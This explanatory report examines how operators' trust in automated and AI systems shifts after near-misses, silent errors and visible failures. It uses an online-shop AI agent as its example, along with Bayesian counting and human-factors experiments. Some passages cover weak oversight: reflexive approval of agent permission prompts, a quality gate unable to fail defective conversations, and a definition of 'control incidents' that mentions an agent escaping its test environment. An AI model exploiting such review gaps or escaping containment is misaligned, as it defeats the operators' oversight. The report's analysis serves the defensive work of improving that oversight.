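# How operators' trust in AI systems changes after near-misses, silent errors and visible failures

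## What counts as trust, a near-miss, a silent error and a visible failure?

Trust in automation is a topic in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Operators are people who use, supervise or approve the work of an automated system and can step in when it goes wrong. They include pilots who use an autopilot and programmers who approve the commands of an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer with some independence. Members of the public who have only heard of the system are not operators. Operators revise their trust after incidents, and how much they revise it depends on what the system did, how the incident ended and who saw it. Incidents are hard to compare because researchers, hospitals and governments use the same words for different events.

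### One error with four endings

Suppose a company has an AI agent manage its online shop's settings, and the agent writes a change that sends orders in foreign currencies to the wrong database table. The error exists as soon as the agent writes the change, but four different outcomes can follow.

1. The engineer who has to approve the change reads it, sees the mistake and rejects it.
2. The engineer approves it without noticing. It goes live on a Friday night, no foreign order comes in all weekend, and on Monday a routine update overwrites it. A colleague finds it in the log a week later.
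3. Foreign orders do come in. The table accepts them and stores the wrong amounts, and nobody notices until an audit two months later.
4. The table rejects the first foreign order, and the shop goes offline within a minute, while the engineer is watching.

The agent made the same mistake each time. Whether it became a near-miss, a silent error or a visible failure depended on factors outside the agent: how carefully the engineer read, who happened to shop that weekend, and how strictly the table checked its input.

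The rejected change and the quiet weekend are both near-misses, events in which a system erred or overstepped and could have caused harm but did not. The rejected change is a caught error, because a barrier stopped the harm. A barrier is anything that can keep a system's error from causing harm, such as a human check, a test, a limit on the agent's permissions or an automatic stop. The quiet weekend is a lucky escape, because the one barrier in place, the engineer's review, had already failed and only chance prevented the harm.

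The two months of wrong amounts are a silent error, which nobody notices when it happens, though someone may discover it later. The time between the error and its discovery is the detection delay. If the company then waits three weeks to tell its customers, those weeks are a disclosure delay and don't count towards the detection delay. The shop going offline is a visible failure because the operator sees the bad result soon after the error. If newspapers report it, it also becomes a public failure, and people who have never used the agent may trust the agent less.

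These terms can overlap because some concern harm and others concern who noticed the error and when. The weekend change was both a near-miss and a silent error, and nobody would have counted it as either if the colleague had not read the log. Any count of near-misses therefore depends on how hard people look for them.

An engineer who thinks worse of the agent after the outage than after the quiet weekend shows outcome bias, which means judging the same decision or error more harshly because it happened to end badly. A harsher view of the shop's design would be fair, though, because the outage exposed a weakness in how it handles rejected orders.

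### Trust, reliance and calibration

The standard definitions come from *Trust in Automation*, a review by Lee and See (2004). It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In this definition, an agent can be a machine or another person. Reliance is a behaviour, and the review links trust to it through a sequence borrowed from social psychology: beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an action if circumstances allow. For example, the engineer at the online shop believes that the agent got its last forty changes right. That belief supports trust, which supports an intention to approve the next change without much reading. Whether the engineer does so also depends on how much other work is waiting and how tedious the change is to check.

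In this report, trust is an operator's belief that a system will do its job when the outcome is uncertain and matters. This definition is loose because questionnaires rarely separate belief from attitude. Reliance, which some researchers call dependence, is what the operator does, either accepting the system's output or leaving it unchecked.

Calibration is the match between an operator's trust and the system's actual reliability on the task at hand. Operators can trust a system too much (overtrust) or too little (distrust). Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. This was a case of overtrust, and also a silent error with a one-day detection delay. Their example of distrust is a group of paper mill operators who rejected automated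 controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

The words "on the task at hand" matter for AI agents because an agent may write good tests but poor database changes. An operator who trusts it equally for both will be wrong about at least one of them. Lee and See use "functional specificity" for the ability to tell such functions apart, and "temporal specificity" for the degree to which trust keeps up with changes in a system's capability over time.

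Complacency is the corresponding fault in behaviour. A complacent operator checks a system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant. Light checking is not complacent in itself. Lee and See report Moray's argument that operators may do best to balance the effort of checking against the probability of a failure. An operator who does this well will still miss some failures, so a missed failure alone does not prove complacency.

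### Why a trust rating and a record of checking can disagree

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people for a rating and reliance by recording what they do. The evidence suggests that one measure cannot stand in for the other. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that had measured both and found that the correlation across people was on average quite low. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised reliance.

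Behaviour can change while reported trust stays the same, so it does not always lag behind trust. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) had people judge whether a picture held more blue or more orange squares. Participants gave a first answer, saw an automated aid's recommendation, then gave a final answer. Over 300 trials the aid's reliability either rose from 50% to 100% or fell from 100% to 50%. Every ten trials, participants rated on a slider how far they agreed with the statement "I can trust the automated detection system". Dependence was how often they switched to the aid's answer when it disagreed with their first one. Among the 80 people analysed, trust ratings stayed flat in both groups, while dependence rose slightly with the improving aid and fell slightly with the worsening one. These changes were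 clear only when the two groups were compared; neither trend was statistically significant on its own.

Measures of trust can also disagree because they recover at different speeds. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, tested 40 drivers in a simulated self-driving car that sometimes swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. The drivers watched the road more as soon as the failure began and less as soon as it ended. Their trust ratings also fell at once, but took time to recover. A researcher who tracked only where the drivers looked would therefore think, shortly after a swerve, that trust had recovered while the ratings were still low.

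Some causes of reliance have little to do with the system. Lee and See list workload, lack of time, the effort of switching the automation on, and the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand. Embarrassment can be another cause. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) found that the students it interviewed trusted human experts to be accurate but often avoided asking them for fear of judgement, and turned instead to AI systems they trusted less.

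Checking can also be a habit. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users, mostly students, and found practically no correlation (r = 0.01) between agreeing that they generally trust a chatbot's answers and agreeing that they double-check them before acting. When Pyae excluded five people who had given the same answer to every question, the correlation was −0.12. A weak link may well exist, but the survey makes a strong one unlikely, at least in what people report about themselves.

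Behavioural records have problems too. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of requests for permission to run a command. Anthropic suspects that many users approve by reflex. The company was arguing for fewer prompts at the time, and a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were harmless. Still, the figure means that a logged approval cannot be taken as proof that the user checked the command.

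Two records of oversight can even point in opposite directions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports on a study in which Anthropic found that experienced users let the agent run without approving each step, yet interrupted it more often. They look more reliant on one measure and more watchful on the other. (The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, on the same study, describes the difference in interruptions as slight.)

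Operators tend to monitor a system less once they trust it, as Lee and See point out, so their trust may keep growing even if occasional faults occur. A high trust rating after a long period with no noticed faults could mean that the system is reliable or that nobody has been checking it.

### Rival meanings of "near-miss"

The best-known research on near-misses uses the term narrowly. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) defines them as events "in which chance played a role in averting failure". Dillon's later definition in *Close encounters* is stricter, requiring that a person has a non-trivial expectation of disaster and escapes it by chance. Dillon's examples are a hurricane that weakens just before it reaches a city and a house that trees happen to shield from a mudslide. By this definition, the quiet weekend at the online shop is a near-miss,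 but the rejected change is not, because the engineer rejected it as part of the job and not by chance. Much of this research measures how dangerous people think a hazard is rather than how much they trust a machine, and results about one do not apply to the other without further evidence.

Hospitals define a near miss almost the other way round. A glossary from Hamad Medical Corporation, a healthcare provider in Qatar, defines it as an incident that did not reach the patient. An incident that reached the patient but did no discernible harm is a "no harm incident". *Patient Safety Definitions*, from the US non-profit Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), makes the same distinction, and counts it as a near miss when a nurse discovers a dispensing error while preparing to give the drug. The typical hospital near miss is therefore a caught error, while Dillon and Tinsley's is a lucky escape.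 But not every caught error is a near miss under IHI's definitions. If a patient recognises a wrong drug and refuses to take it, IHI classes this as an incident because the error reached the patient. By the definitions above, it is also a caught error, because the patient acted as a barrier.

The US standards and security agencies NIST, NSA and CISA have proposed different definitions for AI agents. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published in October 2026, uses the term "control incident" when an agent does something significant without instructions to do so and thereby undermines its operator's rules or safeguards, even if nobody outside is affected. A control near-miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but made one reasonably foreseeable or imminent. An agent that breaks out of its test environment and harms no one has therefore caused a control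 incident, though it would count as a near-miss under a definition based on harm. The agent at the online shop would probably fall into neither category, because it did the job it had been given but did it badly.

Definitions of an "AI incident" differ on whether they include near-misses. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) list the boundary between an incident and a near-miss as an open problem and compare existing definitions. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, accepts an alleged "harm or near harm event". The OECD counts only events that led to harm, and the EU's AI Act mostly does the same, which affects what companies must report by law. AIAAIC, another public collection, defines an incident as an event that "becomes public", as quoted by Agarwal and Nene (2025) in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*.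 A mistake that a reviewer catches inside a company would not qualify unless somebody made it public.

Four of these definitions classify the outcomes at the online shop as follows, if we substitute the live shop for the patient in IHI's terms.

| Ending | Term used here | Dillon and Tinsley | IHI | AI Incident Database | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer rejects the change | Caught error | Not a near-miss | Near miss | Perhaps near harm | No incident |
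| No foreign order arrives | Lucky escape | Near-miss | No-harm incident | Near harm | No incident |
| Wrong amounts for two months | Silent error | Failure | Harm incident | Harm | Incident, if the harm is of a listed kind |
| Shop goes offline | Visible failure | Failure | Harm incident | Harm | Incident, if the harm is of a listed kind |

A broad definition of near-miss, covering any error that causes no harm, suits a discussion of trust because the AI system erred whether the error was caught or luck prevented the harm. But caught errors and lucky escapes need to be counted separately. Both reflect equally badly on the AI system, but the barrier meant to prevent harm worked in the first case and was missing or failed in the second.

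A log that counts caught errors and lucky escapes together as near-misses can hide a decline in reviewing. Suppose there are 100 wrong changes, and four in five of those that go live do no harm. A reviewer who catches 90 lets 10 through, of which 8 are lucky escapes and 2 do harm. If the reviewer grows careless and catches only 50, there are 40 lucky escapes and 10 harmful changes. The combined near-miss count would fall from 98 to 90, which looks like a slight improvement, even though harm had risen fivefold. With separate headings, the rise in lucky escapes from 8 to 40 would be hard to overlook.

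Some cases fall between the two. An engineer who approves almost every change by reflex may happen to read the one that is wrong. This is a caught error because a barrier stopped the harm, but chance played a large part. The log entry will look the same as one from an engineer who reads every line.

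## How much should one incident change an operator's trust?

To say that operators overreact or underreact to an incident, a researcher needs a standard for how far it should have moved them. Simple probability can supply one. The online shop's agent does harm when it makes an error and the barrier, here the engineer's review, lets the error through:

chance of harm per task = error rate × chance that the barrier fails

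*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) multiplies the same product by the severity of the harm. For now, we leave out severity and count every error that gets past the review as harm, even if luck later prevents damage.

### Beta distributions as counts

The engineer does not know either rate exactly. A beta distribution is a standard way to describe a belief about an unknown rate, and its two numbers work like counts of errors and correct results. Beta(2,98) describes the belief of someone who has, in effect, seen the agent get 2 tasks wrong and 98 right. Its mean is 2/(2+98), or 2%. After each new task, the engineer adds one to the matching count. An error gives Beta(3,98), with a mean of 2.97%, and a correct result gives Beta(2,99), with a mean of 1.98%.

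The counts can also represent a vendor's tests or experience with a similar agent. Someone with no prior information can start from Beta(1,1), which makes every error rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) does this for the failures of a self-driving car. From Beta(1,1), ten correct results in a row give Beta(1,11) and an estimated error rate of about 8%. The raw count would give an estimate of zero, which ten tasks are too few to support.

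Larger counts make a belief harder to move. Beta(20,980) also has a mean of 2%, but one more error raises it only to 2.1%.

### One error, several endings

Suppose the engineer's belief about the agent's error rate is Beta(2,98), which has a mean of 2%, and their belief about the review's catch rate is Beta(9,1), or nine errors caught for every one missed. The review is then expected to miss 10% of errors, so the expected chance of harm is 2% × 10%, or 0.20% per task. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that a low chance of harm per interaction accumulates across users and over time. At 0.20% per task, an agent that makes 100 changes a day would do harm about once per working week.

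The table gives the engineer's beliefs after one more task.

| Next task | Agent's error rate | Review's failure rate | Expected harm per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before it) | 2.00% | 10.0% | 0.20%, or 1 in 500 |
| No error | 1.98% | 10.0% | 0.198%, or 1 in 505 |
| Error; the review catches it | 2.97% | 9.1% | 0.27%, or 1 in 370 |
| Error; the change skips review, and only luck prevents harm | 2.97% | 10.0% | 0.30%, or 1 in 337 |
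| Error; the review misses it | 2.97% | 18.2% | 0.54%, or 1 in 185 |

Every error should lower trust in the agent itself by the same amount, whether the reviewer catches it, misses it or never sees it. These outcomes differ only in the evidence they provide about the review. A catch is slight evidence that the reviewer is reliable, but here it isn't enough to offset the error, so expected harm still rises by about a third. If the change went out by an emergency route with no review, the engineer learns nothing about the review, and expected harm rises by about half. If the reviewer misses the error, expected harm nearly triples.

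The quiet weekend belongs in the bottom row with the outage, because what the shoppers did after the review failed isn't evidence about the agent or the engineer. People's feelings may not follow this arithmetic. Dillon and Tinsley found that the risk people feel after a near-miss can differ from the risk they would calculate.

The outcome can still carry some information about the shop. Suppose one in five errors that go live does harm. If that figure rests on ten past cases (a Beta(2,8) distribution), a harmless error lowers it to 18% and a harmful one raises it to 27%. If it rests on a hundred cases, the figure becomes 19.8% after a harmless error and 20.8% after a harmful one. So a harmful error can justify somewhat more worry than a harmless one in a new shop, but hardly any more in a shop with a long record.

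Trust should also fall faster than it recovers. After a caught error, the agent needs 36 correct tasks in a row to bring expected harm back to 0.20%. After a missed error it needs 172, unless the review catches other errors in the meantime. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, found that people's trust in an automated aid moved more after a failure than after a success. This isn't necessarily bias, because the aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and someone who already believed the correct figure should move 2.3, 4 or 9 times as far after a failure. Trust also fell further after the aid failed if the final answer was wrong too, which is harder to justify because the aid had done equally badly either way.

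The benchmark can't say how many points a trust rating should drop, because a mark on a slider is not an error rate. What it gives is the direction of the change and the relative size of the changes after different incidents. (Yang and colleagues also mention a model in which trust itself follows a beta distribution. That model predicts what people do, whereas the calculation here concerns what the evidence supports.)

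### When a caught error is reassuring

Suppose the shop has just hired the reviewer and knows nothing about their work, so its belief about the reviewer's failure rate is Beta(1,1). Expected harm is 2% × 50%, or 1.00%. If the agent then errs and the reviewer catches it, the agent's estimated error rate rises to 2.97%, as before, but the reviewer's estimated failure rate falls from a half to a third. These changes nearly offset each other, leaving expected harm at 0.99%.

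When the agent has a longer record, the evidence that its errors get caught outweighs the evidence that it makes them. If the belief about the agent's error rate is Beta(20,980), the same catch cuts expected harm from 1.00% to 0.70%, because one more error barely changes the estimate of that rate.

As a rule of thumb, a caught error is reassuring when the agent's error count is larger than the total count for the barrier. In the first example those numbers were 2 and 10, so the catch was not reassuring. Even when a catch is reassuring, it supports more confidence only in the agent and reviewer together, not in the agent alone, so it is not a reason to relax the review.

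### Errors that nobody has found

So far we have assumed that the engineer eventually learns of every error. If checks find only 40% of errors, two errors found in 100 outputs imply about five in total (2/0.4), or an error rate of about 5%.

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models' answers. The full formula also allows for false alarms:

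true error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If nobody has confirmed the two flagged outputs, and the checks wrongly flag 1% of good ones, the estimate falls from 5% to 2.6%. The detection and false-alarm rates are also estimates, which adds uncertainty. In one example from Lee and colleagues, getting a confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points takes about 200 hand-labelled cases.

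Operators can measure a checker's detection rate by planting errors and counting how many it finds. In *To Err Is Human*, a 2025 analysis of mistakes in published AI papers, an AI checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes, with rates from 54% for cross-references to 67% for mathematics. Rates varied much more in *Cross-Context Review* (2026), where an AI reviewer working in a fresh session found 48% of factual errors but only 13% of contextual ones. At those rates, two errors found in 100 outputs would mean a true error rate of about 4% if they were factual and 15% if they were contextual. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) adds that this adjustment for missed errors goes wrong if the checker's mistakes cluster in high-risk items and the sample used to measure them does not reflect this.

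If a check never finds defects, no correction can make its results useful. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automated quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. In a set of 220 conversations, the AI judge behind the gate wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. But the developers had connected the gate only to crashes and a few fixed rules, so the notes couldn't make a conversation fail. A gate like that could report zero defects whether the agent was good or terrible.

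The late discovery of a silent error also changes what earlier clean results mean. Suppose the engineer believed that the checks found 80% of errors. If they caught two errors in 100 outputs, the engineer would expect another 0.5 errors among the 98 that passed, a rate of 0.5%. If an audit then shows that the checks find only 40% of errors, the estimate rises to three errors in 98, or 3.1%, making each passed output about six times as likely to be wrong as the engineer had thought. When errors are rare, 100 clean results from a check that finds 40% of them provide about as much evidence of reliability as 40 from a perfect check.

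### Severity and the price of checking

Suppose a second reviewer would catch nine in ten of the errors that the first one misses. At the starting rates, this would prevent harm on 0.18% of tasks. The second reviewer is then worth 18 cents per task if each harmful error costs the shop $100, and $180 per task if each costs $100,000, even though the agent's error rate is 2% in both cases. Srivastava and Sah derive the general result that the level of automation that costs least falls as errors become more severe.

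Severity has some relevance to the error rate, because a severe error can expose a kind of fault the operator did not know about. If the agent deletes a table that nobody asked it to touch, the engineer should start a separate count for unrequested deletions.

The size of a loss can easily distort an estimate of how likely failure was. Srivastava and Sah discuss Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software release. They set the loss equal to the product of the failure rate, a 0.9 chance of harm and a maximum exposure of $500 million, and infer that the release had a 98% chance of failing. But their formula is for the average loss, and $440 million was the loss from one release. The same arithmetic would give a release that caused no loss a failure rate of zero. Starting from a Beta(1,1) prior, one failed release gives an estimated failure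 rate of 67%, and a record of successful releases would lower that estimate.

### Where the assumptions fail

The model treats tasks as independent, but an AI agent's errors are often related. If the agent misreads the shop's tables once and repeats the mistake in 30 changes, the engineer's count rises to 32 errors in 130 tasks, or about 25%, even though one line in the agent's instructions might fix all 30. It would be better to count one fault and record separately how many changes it affected.

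Barriers can fail together too. *ReSonAte* (2021), a method for calculating the risk of autonomous systems while they run, assumes that barriers share no causes of failure. On that assumption, two reviewers who each miss 10% of errors will both miss the same error only 1% of the time. Two AI reviewers built on the same model may do so much more often. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (2021) describes how nuclear engineers allow for this. When one of several redundant parts fails from a cause that could affect the others, analysts raise the others' failure probability to a fixed fraction. If that fraction is 30% and the first reviewer misses an error, the second has a 30% chance of missing it too.

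Error rates can also differ by type of task. If database changes made up half of the agent's tasks and accounted for all three of its errors, the error rate for database changes is 3 in 51, or about 6%, twice the overall rate.

The hardest assumption to keep is that nothing changes. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, use beta distributions to update their estimates of event rates and of how well barriers work, much as this section does. Their invented example is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway, with a barrier that should disengage its camera-based guidance when it goes wrong. The barrier worked in 24 of 32 tests, which gives Beta(24,8) and a success rate of 75%. The operators then relax the rule for disengaging, and the barrier fails in 4 of the next 10 operations. The updated distribution is Beta(30,12), which lowers the estimated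 success rate to 71%. Denney and Pai also raise their estimate of how often the runway markings are obscured. Together, the two changes make the aircraft an estimated 49% more likely to run off the side of the runway, although no aircraft has yet done so.

Even this may be too mild, because the 32 tests came before the operators relaxed the rule. An analyst who started again from Beta(1,1) would put the barrier's success rate at 58%. Denney and Pai accept that analysts must keep checking whether their statistical model still fits. Updates to an AI model can also make the old counts obsolete.

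### Accident-precursor analysis

Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has applied similar logic to "precursors", events that could have led to a reactor accident. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), an analyst enters the failures that occurred into a probability model of the plant, leaves the remaining safeguards at their usual failure rates, and calculates the chance that the event would have ended in damage to the reactor core. An event generally counts as a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. Corrosion and other faults at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio scored six in a thousand in 2002, even though the core was unharmed.

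The NRC also has a rule for silent failures. If an emergency generator fails its monthly test, and the analysts determine that it could not have worked at any time since its last successful test, they count it as broken for the whole month. They then look for other equipment that was out of service during that month. The equivalent at the online shop would be to distrust every foreign order since the last check that would have exposed the wrong amounts.

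Precursors can also help estimate the rate of accidents too rare to count. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) reports that analysts found 169 precursors at US plants from 1969 to 1979 and estimated 2.3 cases of severe core damage per thousand reactor-years. Sattison warns against inferring overall trends from the programme's reports, because the selection rules and models kept changing. In *The Accident Sequence Precursor Analysis*, Modarres, Martz and Kaminskiy (1996) judge the programme useful but call for more care in interpreting its results.

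The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) calls precursors "inherently ambiguous" because the event suggests risk while the absence of an accident suggests safety. Counting past events helps to weigh the two. Before the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, foam from the fuel tank had repeatedly struck shuttles without piercing their heat shields. Investigators found foam strikes on 65 of the 79 missions with usable images. With a Beta(1,1) prior, 65 missions with strikes but no breach would still imply about a 1.5% chance of a breach on the next mission with a strike.

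## What happens to trust after an operator sees the system fail?

When operators see a system fail, their trust usually drops at once and then recovers as the system keeps working. Researchers have found this pattern in simulated factories, spacecraft and cars. Their results differ much more on how far trust drops, how quickly it recovers, and whether operators' behaviour returns to normal along with their trust ratings.

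### Pump faults in a pasteurisation plant

Much of the later work starts from an experiment that Lee and Moray published in 1992. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, which they could control by hand or leave to automatic controllers, and rated their trust in the system from 1 to 10. On trials 26 and 40 a pump developed a fault. Lee and Moray then fitted an equation to the ratings, which Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, adapted for fighter pilots. With the coefficients multiplied out, the original is:

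trust now = 0.570 × last trust − 0.740 × fault now + 0.296 × last fault + 0.062 × output now − 0.013 × last output

"Last" means on the previous trial. Output is a percentage of the best possible performance, and the fault codes 1 to 4 stand for errors of 15%, 20%, 30% and 35% in what the system delivers.

Because of the first term, 57% of any surplus or shortfall in trust carries over to the next trial. If the largest fault lasts for one trial and doesn't reduce output, trust falls by about 3 points. It is half a point below normal on the next trial, when the pump is working again, and 0.3 points below on the one after that. If the fault also cuts output by 20 percentage points, trust falls by 4.2 points at first and is still nearly 1 point below normal on the next trial. If the fault persists, trust keeps falling, from 3 points below normal on the first trial towards 4.1.

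Raeth and Reising report that including data from more than one trial back did not improve the equation's fit. Older trials influence current trust only through their effect on the operator's earlier trust.

The equation describes changes in trust better than levels of trust. With perfect output and no faults, its predicted trust settles at 11.4 on a ten-point scale. It has no separate terms for gains and losses, so it can't show whether trust falls faster than it rises.

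In a doctoral thesis on the same kind of plant, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) also found that a fault affected trust for several trials. Operators' trust, their confidence in their own manual control and their individual biases together accounted for between 61% and 87% of the variance in how much they used the three automatic controllers.

### A wrong diagnosis in a space capsule

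In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had engineering students supervise a space capsule's simulated life-support system. When a fault occurred, an automated aid identified it and offered to repair it. The students could check the diagnosis against the capsule's readings before accepting it.

The second of their two experiments had 88 participants in four groups of 22. Two groups worked through 20 correct diagnoses before the aid gave a wrong one at the end of the session. One of these groups had also seen a wrong diagnosis at the start.

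Among the students with no early failure, trust rose until the aid's mistake at the end, which lowered it to slightly below its starting level. The students who saw the aid fail at the start lost trust sharply and had not regained it after five correct diagnoses. Their trust recovered slowly over the next ten. The second failure lowered it less than the first had. Manzey and colleagues estimate that about 20 correct diagnoses made up for one early failure. The estimate is rough because the students gave no rating between the fifteenth correct diagnosis and the second failure.

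Students who had seen the early failure looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis, against 92.0% for the others, and they kept checking more after their trust ratings recovered. The extra checking seems to have helped them catch the wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. Across all four groups, 2 of the 44 students who had seen the aid fail earlier accepted that diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not.

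Five of those 11 students had opened every reading that would have exposed the mistake. Four of the five could not correctly recall what they had seen, so they had apparently opened the readings without taking them in, which a log of their clicks would not reveal.

### Malfunctions in a simulated car

Two driving-simulator experiments at Ulm University distinguished malfunctions from take-over requests, in which an automated car reaches a limit of its design and hands control back to the driver. In the first experiment, 31 people played Tetris on a tablet while the car drove along a motorway and overtook other vehicles. For 16 of them, the car malfunctioned about halfway through, gave a warning and stopped at the side of the road. Their average trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06 on a seven-point scale, then rose to 5.74 after one more uneventful overtaking manoeuvre. Three manoeuvres after the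 malfunction, their trust did not differ significantly from that of the 15 drivers whose car had worked throughout.

The first take-over request also lowered trust briefly. A second one, near the end of the drive, had a more lasting effect. Among drivers who had seen no malfunction, trust fell from 5.72 to 5.12, and then to 5.02 after the car resumed driving. A driver who had expected the car to manage the whole trip would have good reason to expect less of it afterwards, even though a car that requests a take-over at the limit of its abilities is working as designed.

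The second experiment, with 47 people, tested whether preparation helps. Some drivers learned beforehand that glare from large white surfaces could confuse the sensors, and experienced a malfunction during practice. When a malfunction occurred later, their trust barely changed (5.75 to 5.67), while trust among unprepared drivers fell from 5.60 to 5.13. The warning did not measurably reduce trust at the start of the drive. The groups were small, with 11 to 13 people each. The prepared drivers also received both the explanation and the practice, so either could have made the difference.

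Trust in the car recovered after one manoeuvre, while trust in the diagnostic aid took around 20 successes to recover. One reason may be that the car signalled its failure and stopped safely. The aid presented its wrong diagnosis in the same way as its correct ones, so a student who had seen one mistake had reason to doubt every later diagnosis. The drivers had also experienced a harmless malfunction during practice, so the failure in the experiment was not their first.

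### How lopsided is trust?

In most of the experiments, including the one by Yang and colleagues, trust was easier to lose than to gain. The difference is harder to quantify. Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, gives an "asymmetry ratio" of about 1.50, meaning that a failure lowers trust one and a half times as much as a success raises it. Kalluri attributes this figure to *Evolving Trust in Robots*, a 2021 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues of what makes people trust robots.

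The attribution of the 1.5 figure to the meta-analysis is doubtful. The table that Kalluri reproduces from the meta-analysis contains only correlations, such as 0.60 between a robot's performance and people's trust in it. These measure how closely two things go together, not whether trust moves further after a failure than after a success. The abstract of *Evolving Trust in Robots* describes the factors that predict trust and mentions no asymmetry. Kalluri also gives two different sizes for the meta-analysis, 69 studies with 7,769 participants and 142 studies with 7,458 participants. The second pair are the totals of the table's rows, which would count a study twice if it appeared in two rows. Kalluri's own simulation produced ratios between 0.07 and 0.55. Using 1.5 in a model of trust would be unjustified without first finding the calculation behind it.

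There is also little reason to expect the ratio of trust lost after a failure to trust gained after a success to be the same for every system. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 students worked with a four-legged robot that fetched foam bricks and counted stock. In the fetching task, trust rose by 11.2 points out of 100 after a success and fell by 19.5 after a failure, a ratio of 1.7. In the counting task the ratio was 2.2. The drivers at Ulm lost 0.63 points after the malfunction and gained 0.68 after the next manoeuvre, a ratio of about 0.9.

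Up to its second failure, the aid in the space capsule had been right 20 times out of 21. By the benchmark from the previous section, someone who already knew that rate should change their trust 20 times as much after a failure as after a success. The slow recovery that Manzey and colleagues found therefore looks roughly proportionate. The drivers' recovery of trust is harder to justify, since one good manoeuvre is weak evidence that a car has stopped malfunctioning, but they may have concluded that its malfunctions were harmless.

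Some evidence suggests that trust becomes more stable with experience, as the benchmark also implies. In the space capsule, trust fell less after the second failure than after the first. But among the students who worked with Naderi and colleagues' robot, trust fell 20.1 points after its second failure, slightly more than after its first. The second failure came in a different task, and the students had seen only a handful of tasks by then, perhaps too few for their opinions to stabilize.

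### What makes the drop larger or smaller

Operators lose more trust in a system when it makes mistakes they would not have made themselves. In 2006 Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson asked people to detect targets with the help of an automated aid. The aid made mistakes on easy trials for some groups and only on difficult trials for others. People who saw it get easy trials wrong trusted it less and overruled it more often on the difficult trials as well, where they needed help, and their overall performance suffered.

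An AI system's mistakes on easy tasks may be a poor guide to how it handles difficult ones, because a machine can fail at something people find easy and still do well at something they find hard. It is natural to expect otherwise, since a colleague who can't do easy sums will probably fail at hard ones.

A failure should also reduce trust less when it follows a longer run of correct results. By the counting method of the previous section, with no prior information, an error after five correct results raises the estimated error rate from 14% to 25%, while an error after 20 raises it only from 4.5% to 8.7%. People do not seem to discount late failures that much. If the students in the space capsule had seen five correct diagnoses in training, then 20 more correct ones and a single mistake should have lowered their estimate of the aid's error rate from 14% to 7%. But their trust ended slightly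 below where it began. They may have given too much weight to what they had just seen, or suspected that the aid had broken.

Measuring trust only at the end of a task can make early failures look harmless. In a 2013 experiment with a robot, Desai and colleagues measured people's trust both during the task and at the end. Trust lost after early failures had time to recover, so the final ratings did not show the drop.

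For warning systems, the effect on trust also depends on the kind of error. In principle, an operator who has seen many false alarms should respond less urgently to the next alarm but can still relax when the system is quiet. An operator who has seen many misses, where the system gave no alarm for a real problem, should still respond urgently to alarms but be less able to relax when the system is quiet.

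Experiments have produced mixed results on whether false alarms and misses affect operators differently. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found in 2007 that false alarms hurt performance more than misses did. False alarms made operators slower to respond to alarms and less willing to rely on the system when it was silent, while misses mainly reduced their reliance on its silence. Madhavan and colleagues, however, found that when the system made errors on easy tasks, misses and false alarms had much the same effect.

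Part of the disagreement may come from how noticeable each type of error is. A false alarm interrupts the operator, who then looks and finds nothing. The operator learns of a miss only by noticing the problem some other way, so an experiment that points out every miss will make misses seem worse than they would at work. Operators' beliefs about the error rate also matter, wherever those beliefs come from. In 1995 Bliss, Dunn and Fuller found that people responded more slowly to an alarm with a record of false alarms, but that a rumour overstating the alarm's reliability could offset this effect.

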